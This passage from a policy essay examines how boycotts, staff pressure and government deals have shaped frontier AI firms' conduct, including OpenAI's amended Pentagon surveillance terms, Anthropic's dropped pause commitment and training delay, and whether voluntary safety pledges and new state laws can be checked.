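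But the companies caused some of the delay by using voluntary promises to hold off regulation. A movement that refuses to accept such promises in place of rules might not need 45 years. The promises eventually hurt the companies too, because lawyers used the Frank Statement as evidence of bad faith in many of the later lawsuits. A public commitment that nobody can enforce today may still be useful in court once documents show what the company knew when making it.

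Congress finally gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009. Since 2010, federal regulations have banned branded merchandise and brand sponsorship by all cigarette companies, including those that never joined the settlement.

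## What public pressure has won from frontier AI firms

The clearest concession that public pressure has helped win from a frontier AI firm came in March 2026, when OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tightened the surveillance terms of its agreement with the US military three days after announcing the deal. The concession consists of two sentences in the contract. A boycott was under way, but OpenAI also faced hostile press coverage, unhappy staff and a rival that had just refused similar work. Anthropic took a bigger step in November when it delayed training its next model, but no direct evidence connects that decision to a campaign.

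### Who leads, and who could press them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the most capable models on public sale, and the gaps between them are small. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one score, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, five points above the previous record, set by an OpenAI model. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so that lead equals roughly four months of progress. Anthropic held it for about a week before Epoch AI reported, on 17 November, that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2.

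Meta is further behind. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 on its index and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, although this comparison leaves out a stronger version of Muse Wonder. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the leaders by some months. If a campaign persuaded all three leaders to stop, the followers might catch up within a year. They might also slow down if they had no new American models to learn from. The Next Web reports that US security agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones. But American consumers have little influence over a Chinese laboratory, and nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

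Campaigners can reach OpenAI and Google through ordinary users. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September, and Google's Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users. Anthropic depends much less on ordinary users. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. Yet *Fortune* reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI reportedly made in all of 2025. Most of that presumably comes from businesses and software developers, so campaigners would probably do better to target a university or bank that buys Claude than people who use the app.

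Staff have a different kind of influence, because a researcher who resigns can take scarce skills to a competitor. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so campaigners can now reach its investors by buying a few shares and filing motions, as the Humane Society did at food companies. Cloud providers, which rent out the computers that models run on, could in theory cut a firm off. But Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and a supplier that expects some of that money has little reason to help a campaign.

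### A small first target

In 2023 Johnston had feared that AI firms had too much to lose to give in to pressure, but in 2024 his new group, The Midas Project, launched its first major campaign. Its target was Cognition, a start-up whose product, Devin, writes and runs code largely by itself. By then, nearly all the leading AI companies had published or announced a policy on testing their models for dangerous abilities. Cognition had published no safety policy that Johnston could find, and it didn't answer his emails. He asked it to release one that met the industry's standard.

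He chose Cognition partly because it was small, though investors already valued it at $2 billion. He expected a campaign against a bigger target to need more resources, and he wanted to gain supporters before taking on the largest firms. Animal groups had done the same, starting with local restaurants that served foie gras and working up to McDonald's. He also relied on small donors, because campaigns against AI companies were too controversial for some foundations.

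One reader objected that Cognition didn't train frontier models and mostly built on other companies' models, so changing its policy would do little about the dangers of frontier training. The reader added that companies like it would probably be bought or fade away. Johnston largely agreed that the model developers mattered more. Another reader doubted that public pressure could influence a company that sells to businesses, but conceded the point after Johnston cited caterers, such as those that had started the cage-free wave, for whom losing one customer is a serious threat because each is worth so much.

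On 4 September 2024 Cognition published its first *Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids customers to create malware, spy on people or break into computer systems, and encourages them to have a person review the code. It doesn't cover how Cognition tests Devin before releasing it, which is what Johnston had asked about. The campaign may have hastened the policy, though it had demanded a different safety document. The policy doesn't mention the campaign, and a growing software company would probably have needed such rules anyway. Cognition hasn't faded either, and in January 2026 it extended the policy to cover several products.

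### QuitGPT before the Pentagon deal

The largest campaign against a frontier firm began in early February 2026 over political donations. Everything-PR reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. The couple gave another $25 million to Leading the Future, which lobbies for looser AI regulation, according to The Financial News (2026). Campaigners also objected that the US immigration enforcement agency was screening job applicants' résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model.

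In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a non-profit that helps tech workers disclose information, the organisers of the QuitGPT boycott said one of their first Instagram posts got 20 million views. They credited the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman with the advice that the best boycotts are narrow and easy. *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* quotes his argument that switching to an equally good chatbot took ten seconds and that OpenAI's investors were watching its subscriber numbers closely.

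Egorov and Harstad's model predicts that boycotts work in roughly this kind of market. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reports that the marketing expert Scott Galloway had called for a broader campaign, in which Americans would leave Apple, Amazon, Google and Meta as well, and that Lucy Atkinson of the University of Texas doubted many could. QuitGPT's organisers say Galloway later narrowed his campaign to ChatGPT.

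Even so, QuitGPT won nothing from OpenAI in February. The company said that it had given no money to such funds itself and that its executives' donations were personal.

### From the deal to the amendment

Anthropic had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to let the military use the company's models for "all lawful purposes" or lose the contract. Amodei refused because Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products within six months, and Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

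Hours later, on 27 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a deal of his own. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users posting guides to deleting ChatGPT accounts and moving to Claude. On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of ChatGPT's app rose 295% from the day before. One-star reviews rose 775% that Saturday. From 28 February to 3 March, average daily uninstalls were three times their level over the previous 30 days.

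Claude reached first place in Apple's US app store that day, up from 124th a month earlier. On 2 March, Lee recorded more American downloads of Claude than of ChatGPT for the first time. Not all of this was due to the Pentagon, because Claude had already been in the top ten since Anthropic's Super Bowl ads, which mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT.

Actual use fell much less. ChatGPT's daily American users were down 2% on the previous week. Visits to its website fell by 17%, but that figure compares a Sunday with a Monday, so the weekend may explain some of the fall. Lee gives no absolute number of uninstalls, and deleting an app doesn't by itself cancel a subscription.

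Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Altman asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to rework the contract. On 2 March Altman told staff that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the announcement, which had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The company published new terms the same day, although Axios reported that the two sides hadn't yet formally signed them.

### What the new terms cover

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes short extracts from the original contract and the two added sentences in full. The company describes the limit on intelligence agencies but doesn't quote it.

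| Subject | Original terms | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Watching Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Data bought from commercial brokers | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking or monitoring with it |
| Military intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Intelligence work allowed within existing law | Use would need a new agreement |
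| Autonomous weapons | Barred where law or policy requires human control | Unchanged |

The row on bought data is the most important. American companies collect and sell records of where people go, what they read online and how they spend money, and Axios points out that the original wording would still have allowed these records to be analyzed. The amendment covers a real practice, since the military has used such records before. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency bought Americans' location data without a warrant. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, accepting that the first version had "left legitimate questions unanswered".

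Critics doubt that the new wording would stop much. It bans only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, and American agencies have long collected Americans' messages incidentally while spying on foreigners. In 2013 the director of national intelligence told the Senate that the NSA did "not wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans, and leaked documents soon showed that it routinely did. The second sentence of the new wording also states only what the Pentagon "understands" the first to mean.

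OpenAI hasn't released the whole contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that only the full text could settle the matter. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the army, didn't believe the contract contained the limit on intelligence agencies. Neither The Intercept nor Carson is neutral, since The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright and Anthropic partly funds a political group that Carson co-founded. But Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, weakened her own case by saying that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercial data at scale. A declassified government report from 2022 describes the Pentagon collecting such data.

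OpenAI replies that it has safeguards beyond the contract's wording. Its models run only on cloud computers, where it controls the safety filters, and its own security-cleared engineers work alongside the military. It says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. These are better safeguards than most food companies ever offered, but OpenAI would be checking a customer with more than two million service members. Altman reportedly told staff that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology. Outsiders can't see the results of OpenAI's checks, so they can't tell whether the military is keeping to the new terms.

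### How many people quit

QuitGPT's totals grew quickly, but they count different things.

| Date (2026) | Campaign's total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | 700,000 | Pledges |
| Around 2 March | 1.5 million | Cancelling, sharing a post or signing up |
| Early March | 2.5 million | Actions of any kind |
| Later in the year | 4.5 million | Joining through social media or the petition |

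MediaPost reported that 1.5 million of the 2.5 million had cancelled paid subscriptions. That is hard to believe, because Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* gives 1.5 million as the campaign's total for everyone who had taken any of three actions, two of which cost nothing. The introduction to *Raving Against the Machine* credits the campaign with more than four million cancellations, but the organisers estimate that they directly caused just over 200,000. Psst.org hadn't verified any of these numbers.

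At most, if 1.5 million people really cancelled and would otherwise have paid $20 a month for another year, OpenAI would lose $360 million, or 2.7% of its reported 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion. If 200,000 cancelled, it would lose $48 million, or 0.4%. The organisers also claim to have cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, about 31 times the smaller loss, but OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in which anyone could have observed such a drop.

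ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. If both figures count the same products, which they may not, OpenAI was adding nearly eight million users a week, and the 4.5 million people who joined QuitGPT would equal about four days of growth. ChatGPT had lost far more market share to ordinary competition. Its share of the American mobile market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year before the boycott began, according to an estimate The Financial News attributes to the research firm Apptopia.

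Campaigns have better odds when they target large customers rather than individual subscribers, because they don't need millions of strangers to change their habits. QuitGPT's organisers say that one supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an OpenAI contract worth more than $1 million a year. That is as much revenue as about 4,200 individual subscriptions. Students used the same approach against Sodexo in 2015.

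### What moved OpenAI

The QuitGPT boycott had been running for about three weeks before the Pentagon deal and had won nothing. OpenAI then changed the contract within three days, once reporters, lawyers, staff and a rival were also involved, which suggests that the boycott was not enough by itself. But the two demands were different. In February, the organisers mainly wanted Brockman to stop donating his own money, which OpenAI could say was not its responsibility. In March, OpenAI could answer critics by adding two sentences to the contract.

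QuitGPT's street protest came too late to have caused the change. According to Open Magazine's *‘QuitGPT’*, 40 to 50 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March, the day after the company published the new terms.

The case for crediting staff is stronger. More than 900 employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter demanding that their companies reject Pentagon surveillance contracts, and Altman sent his apology to employees before posting it publicly. Press coverage mattered too, because outside critics had identified the problem of purchased data, and Altman spent part of the weekend answering questions about the deal on X.

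Anthropic's refusal probably mattered most. It turned an obscure question about contract wording into national news and gave angry users an obvious alternative. Without it, few people would have looked closely at what OpenAI had agreed to. QuitGPT then gave some of those users a shared name and instructions, though many would surely have left anyway. No public document shows how Altman weighed these pressures, so this ranking is a judgement based on the timing.

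In Johnston's terms, the concession cost was tiny. OpenAI kept a contract worth up to $200 million, and a Pentagon official insisted that the dispute had never been about mass surveillance. A loss of even $48 million in subscriptions would have justified adding two sentences. The episode therefore provides little evidence about whether similar pressure could make a firm give up a contract, let alone delay a model.

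QuitGPT's organisers say they will continue their campaign despite the amendment, until someone has verified that OpenAI has met their demands. They want OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and the company to refuse to let its AI be used in mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons.

### When a rival takes the work

Anthropic's refusal left the Pentagon without a replacement for only a few hours. OpenAI says its contract has stronger safeguards than Anthropic's earlier one, and that it asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. If so, the refusal may have improved the rules for military use of AI. But the military still got a frontier model, and a less careful replacement could have accepted worse terms, so how well one firm's restraint protects the public depends on whether its closest rivals share it.

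Anthropic's restraint also hurt it. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the company's designation as a supply-chain risk, although a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. The dispute didn't ruin the company, whose third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier, mostly for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon.

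The QuitGPT boycott had a similar weakness, because it recommended Claude and Gemini alongside some small, privacy-focused chatbots. Switching from ChatGPT to Claude makes sense for someone who objects to OpenAI's politics, but someone who wants all the firms to slow down would mostly be moving money from OpenAI to a competitor that is building equally powerful models.

### Towards politicians, and a wider boycott

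By the summer, QuitGPT was putting much of its effort into elections. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* asks politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, the fund that Brockman supports. It lists more than 50 allied groups, and the signatories include Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts. A candidate can decide alone to turn down a donation, so this is still a kind of pressure campaign, aimed at politicians. If it works, it will mainly help people who want AI laws.

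On 10 August more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, reports that they stayed for two hours and that police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. QuitGPT organised the protest with the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, as part of a month of actions in more than 20 states. Some signs read "OpenAI bought my Senator", and the organisers called on politicians to "Dump Big Tech". Most of the protesters' demands were for politicians rather than OpenAI.

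In September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a boycott of all generative AI. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) argues that the frontier firms are knowingly doing something dangerous without public consent or a serious plan to control it. It quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Marcus thinks extinction is unlikely but fears disasters such as engineered diseases and attacks on infrastructure. He would lift the boycott if the firms got "their house in order", and until then he wants them to stop building, or at least deploying, AI that people can't trust. He answers the objection that China would carry on by saying that America should make a deal with it.

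He thinks all the leading firms share the problem, so his proposal fits that diagnosis better than QuitGPT's does. But it gives up the two advantages that Bregman recommended: an easy substitute for users, and a specific demand that a single company could meet to end the boycott. It also uses Hubinger's frankness as an argument against his employer, the kind of incentive that Johnston had warned could teach AI companies to keep quiet.

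### Anthropic's share sale and its delay

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signatories, who included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the fact that in February Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

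Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of them at $83 each, and the price rose 17% on the first day, according to the Associated Press. The price fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December it was about 45% above that level. Shares in AI companies had been swinging widely all autumn, so the brief fall is weak evidence that the statement had any effect. Large investors also had only one day to reconsider.

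Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Together, these steps are much closer to what campaigners for a slowdown want than anything OpenAI conceded in March.

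Amodei said that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, which means making models behave as intended, and that no incident had prompted it. The statement may have influenced him, since it attacked Anthropic for racing and he then slowed down a little. But the timing fits other explanations at least as well. Before the statement, METR had reported on 5 November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and five days later the company said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. And if Anthropic had wanted to protect its share sale from critics, announcing the delay before the sale would have made more sense than announcing it 11 days after.

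The delay weakens the idea that competition prevents any frontier firm from slowing down alone. At the recent rate of progress, six weeks amounts to about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's scale, a third of the margin by which Claude Fable 5.2 had broken the record, so Anthropic could expect to stay near the front. The safety benefit may also be small. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research is continuing during the delay.

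## Whether AI firms have kept their safety promises

By the end of 2024, 16 AI companies had published evidence that they were doing about half of what they had promised the White House. They have made more promises since, some with firm dates but none with a stated penalty for failure. Anthropic has withdrawn one of the strictest, a commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and California's took effect less than a year after it was introduced.

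### The 2023 commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned 30 phrases from the commitments into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company runs a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point for each "yes" supported by its own publications up to 31 December 2024.

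The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%. The frontier firms did much better than the average, which also covers companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, whose main business is other software.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and audio | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
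| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Testing models by attacking them | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Wang and colleagues report that companies scored an average of 17% for protecting weights in their summary and 23% in their results. The averages differ because the first counts Palantir as zero and the second gives it full marks. Either way, the companies scored worst in this area.

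A score of zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company that protects its model weights well has good reason not to describe how. Even so, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each disclosed enough about their weight security to score 67%, so the others could presumably have said more. Secrecy is a much weaker explanation for the low score on rewards for reporting flaws, where eight companies scored zero, because a reward works only if outsiders know about it.

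Other scores are too generous. Half of the companies made no models that produce images or audio, so they automatically met the commitment to mark such material. Without the four questions about that commitment, the average for all 16 companies falls to about 47%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any reasonable step, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

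Johnston thought these commitments were vague when the companies made them, and the scoring supports him. Two researchers judged every answer separately and agreed on 76% of them. If they had tossed coins instead, they would have agreed on about 50%. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording. They settled the disagreements by discussion, but a company could reasonably dispute many of the results.

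They recommend that future commitments include a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Commitments should also fit what each company does, since there is little point in asking a company that trains no models to guard model weights. The public should be able to verify them, for example through a report six months after signing that lists what the company did under each commitment. The company could also report what it changed because of its promise. The scores can't show that, since all 16 companies reported what their models could do but would surely have advertised it anyway.

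### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments obtained a more ambitious set of promises from 16 companies, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. Each company promised to publish a framework setting out how it would measure severe risks and which levels it would consider intolerable. According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels, and to release details of the levels before another summit in France in early 2025.

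Four more companies later joined the 16 original signatories. Twelve of the 20 have published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the 12, which include every leading American developer. Six of the original signatories were still missing from that list in December 2025, about ten months after the French summit: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

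Ten of the original 16 AI companies, or 63%, had published the document they had promised. Food companies had fulfilled almost the same share of their cage-free pledges by February 2026, even though they needed farmers to build barns and the AI companies only had to write a document.

METR's figure counts published frameworks without grading them. Publishing a framework fulfils the part of the Seoul promise that outsiders can see. The more important part is holding back a model that crosses the company's limit, and the company itself sets that limit, runs the test and interprets the result. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) call for approaches that are "appropriately transparent" to outsiders, which leaves each company plenty of room to decide what is appropriate.

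### How Anthropic dropped its pause

Anthropic had made a similar promise on its own in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research centre GovAI.

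Anthropic's safety policy had some effect. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company turned these filters on in May 2025. Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the most demanding safeguards are now in the second group. Anthropic also publishes a safety roadmap, whose goals it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with some redactions. The policy requires outside experts to review these reports under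 certain conditions, which Anthropic's models did not yet meet at the time.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, it had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available by the time longer laboratory studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and American politics had turned against regulation. Third, no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had said in a report that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

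Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who put it more bluntly to *TIME*, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' help.

The first reason is a fair criticism of the old policy, but it doesn't require dropping the pause. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it had added the safeguards as a precaution, and it could have kept doing so. The third reason is stranger, because a promise to pause when safeguards are inadequate matters most when adequate safeguards are impossible. Anthropic was in effect saying that it might soon have to pause.

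The argument about competitors is stronger. If Anthropic paused alone, the world might get equally dangerous models from less careful companies. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. Since then, the pause had become more likely and much more expensive, which is what Johnston's comparison of costs would predict.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that safety promises from any AI laboratory are worthless. He asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

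It may be too strong to say that Anthropic broke its promise, because it withdrew the promise before anyone had shown that it had to act on it. It also published its reasons, whereas the grocer Albertsons quietly deleted its cage-free target. But a promise gives the public very little protection if a company can withdraw it just before it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, which, as written, still oblige it not to develop models whose risks it can't contain. It can say that it sets its own limits under that agreement, and nobody has the power to rule otherwise.

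Anthropic issued three further versions of the policy by 26 May. In November it delayed training its next model, though no binding promise required it to. A company's leaders can evidently choose restraint, but the old promise was meant to ensure restraint even when they didn't want it.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has also preferred promises to regulation. In August 2026 AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models, but Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public would not see the text. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked President Trump to release it. While the text is private, outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept the agreement.

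Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made the next agreement publicly, signing a four-point accord at the White House on 29 September. They promised to set up internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, give the staff who oversee this enough authority, get independent assessments, and have a board committee review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that many security incidents had helped make safety concerns urgent, above all a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over the hack.

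President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced any way to enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

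The September text had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets them out. SpaceX, which owns xAI, appears in xAI's place.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
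| End of December 2026 | Publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

These promises are better than those of 2023. Each has a deadline within two months, and a reporter can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan points out that the promises set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and keep its promise in full, even if it received its first audit years later.

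A company that picks and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, as a clothing brand can with factory inspectors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this part of the deal a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. The question is a good one, though her firm sells audits of this kind and would gain from strict rules about who may do them.

Within days, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies signed a vaguer agreement on ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. King Charles had invited them to Dumfries House in Scotland. LaCasse says in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that a British foundation drafted the text and that negotiations took two months. Companies can sign general principles this quickly partly because the principles commit them to so little.

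### Three state laws

California took only nine months to enact a frontier AI law, SB 53, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in January 2025 and Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September. It took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will take effect at the start of 2027.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | January 2025 | March 2025 | No earlier than January 2025 |
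| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Introduction to force | 12 months | 22 months | At most 24 months |
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Similar |
| Deadline to report incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Not compared here |
| Also requires | Protection for whistleblowers | Registration by developers | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |

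The Illinois date is the latest possible one, because bills there lapse at the end of each two-year legislature. The duties in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Leading American restaurants and convenience stores took more than six years on average to fulfil their cage-free promises, so a law that binds companies within one or two years is not slow. This comparison somewhat overstates the law's speed, because Wiener had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, which Newsom vetoed that September. Counting from that bill, California took almost two years and ended up with a weaker law. The successful laws also mostly require documents and reports that the largest firms were already producing in some form. A law ordering companies to stop training would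 meet far more resistance.

Under the White House accord, companies should hire auditors a year before Illinois first requires an audit, but they can decide how soon to complete the first audit. Illinois requires one every year. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will replace the best human researchers in 2027, even the first Illinois audit will come too late to check the companies before then.

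The penalties are also small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The fine itself is unlikely to change what a frontier firm does, though a public finding that it broke the law might worry investors and business customers.

SB 53 makes one kind of promise enforceable. A large developer has to follow the safety framework it publishes and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. It can still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. Anthropic says the documents it uses to address state requirements include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which suggests that companies may put their legal duties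 in one document and their most ambitious goals in another.

These laws also bear on whether companies' promises prevent regulation or prepare the way for it. GovAI says that voluntary frameworks such as Anthropic's served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Cage-free pledges probably helped cage bans in the same way. In Washington, however, the promises may be hindering regulation. Duball describes the September accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes, and the tobacco companies' 1964 advertising code served a similar purpose. Congress has also tried more than once to override state AI rules. But Trump would probably have opposed a federal law even if the AI companies had promised nothing.

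### What checking would take

Outsiders can check promises to publish a document or appoint somebody by a certain date much more easily than promises about what a company does inside its own systems.

| Promise | Who secured it | What outsiders can check | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | US government | Whatever companies publish | Most security measures |
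| Seoul commitments, 2024 | British and South Korean governments | Whether a framework appeared on time | Whether a company would stop at its own limit |
| Anthropic's risk reports, 2026 | Anthropic itself | Whether a report appears every three to six months | Evidence that the company redacts |
| White House accord, 2026 | US government | Whether a company names an auditor | How much the auditor sees |
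| OpenAI's amended Pentagon terms, 2026 | Staff, critics and customers | The published extracts | The rest of the contract and how the military uses the models |

To check whether a company protects its model weights, an auditor would need to see who can copy them, read the access logs and hire people to try to steal them. The auditor could then publish whether the company had passed without helping thieves by describing its defences. A promise to stop at a dangerous level of capability is harder to check, because the auditor would also need to test the model before the company added its safeguards, and somebody would have to decide beforehand which result means the company should stop. Anthropic's experience with biology tests suggests that choosing this threshold is harder than running the test.

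AI companies could do some of this checking internally. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes auditors with direct access to senior management and unrestricted access to internal information, as is already standard at listed companies. These auditors could check more often and in more depth than most outsiders, but they would report to the company's leaders, so the public would learn only what those leaders chose to release. SB 53's whistleblower protections help a little, since an employee who sees that a public claim is false can report it with less fear of being fired.

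In November 2026 METR, an outside reviewer working from Anthropic's internal data, said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's research was speeding up. But none of the AI promises in the table gives an outside inspector the kind of power that engineers had over Bangladesh's garment factories under the Accord.

Governments secured most of these promises, helped by their power to threaten regulation and to offer contracts and public appearances with the president. The 2023 commitments were explicitly meant to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Campaigners can claim some credit for OpenAI's amended Pentagon terms and perhaps for Cognition's usage policy, but neither concession limits how a firm trains its most capable models.

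Campaigners may gain more by checking the promises governments have already won. Wang and colleagues point to an index that has scored telecommunications and technology companies since 2015 on how well they respect users' rights. Kogen interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups and found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy facts to use. An AI campaign could start with the six companies' New Year deadlines and ask each company who its auditor is, what the auditor may see and when the public will read the results.
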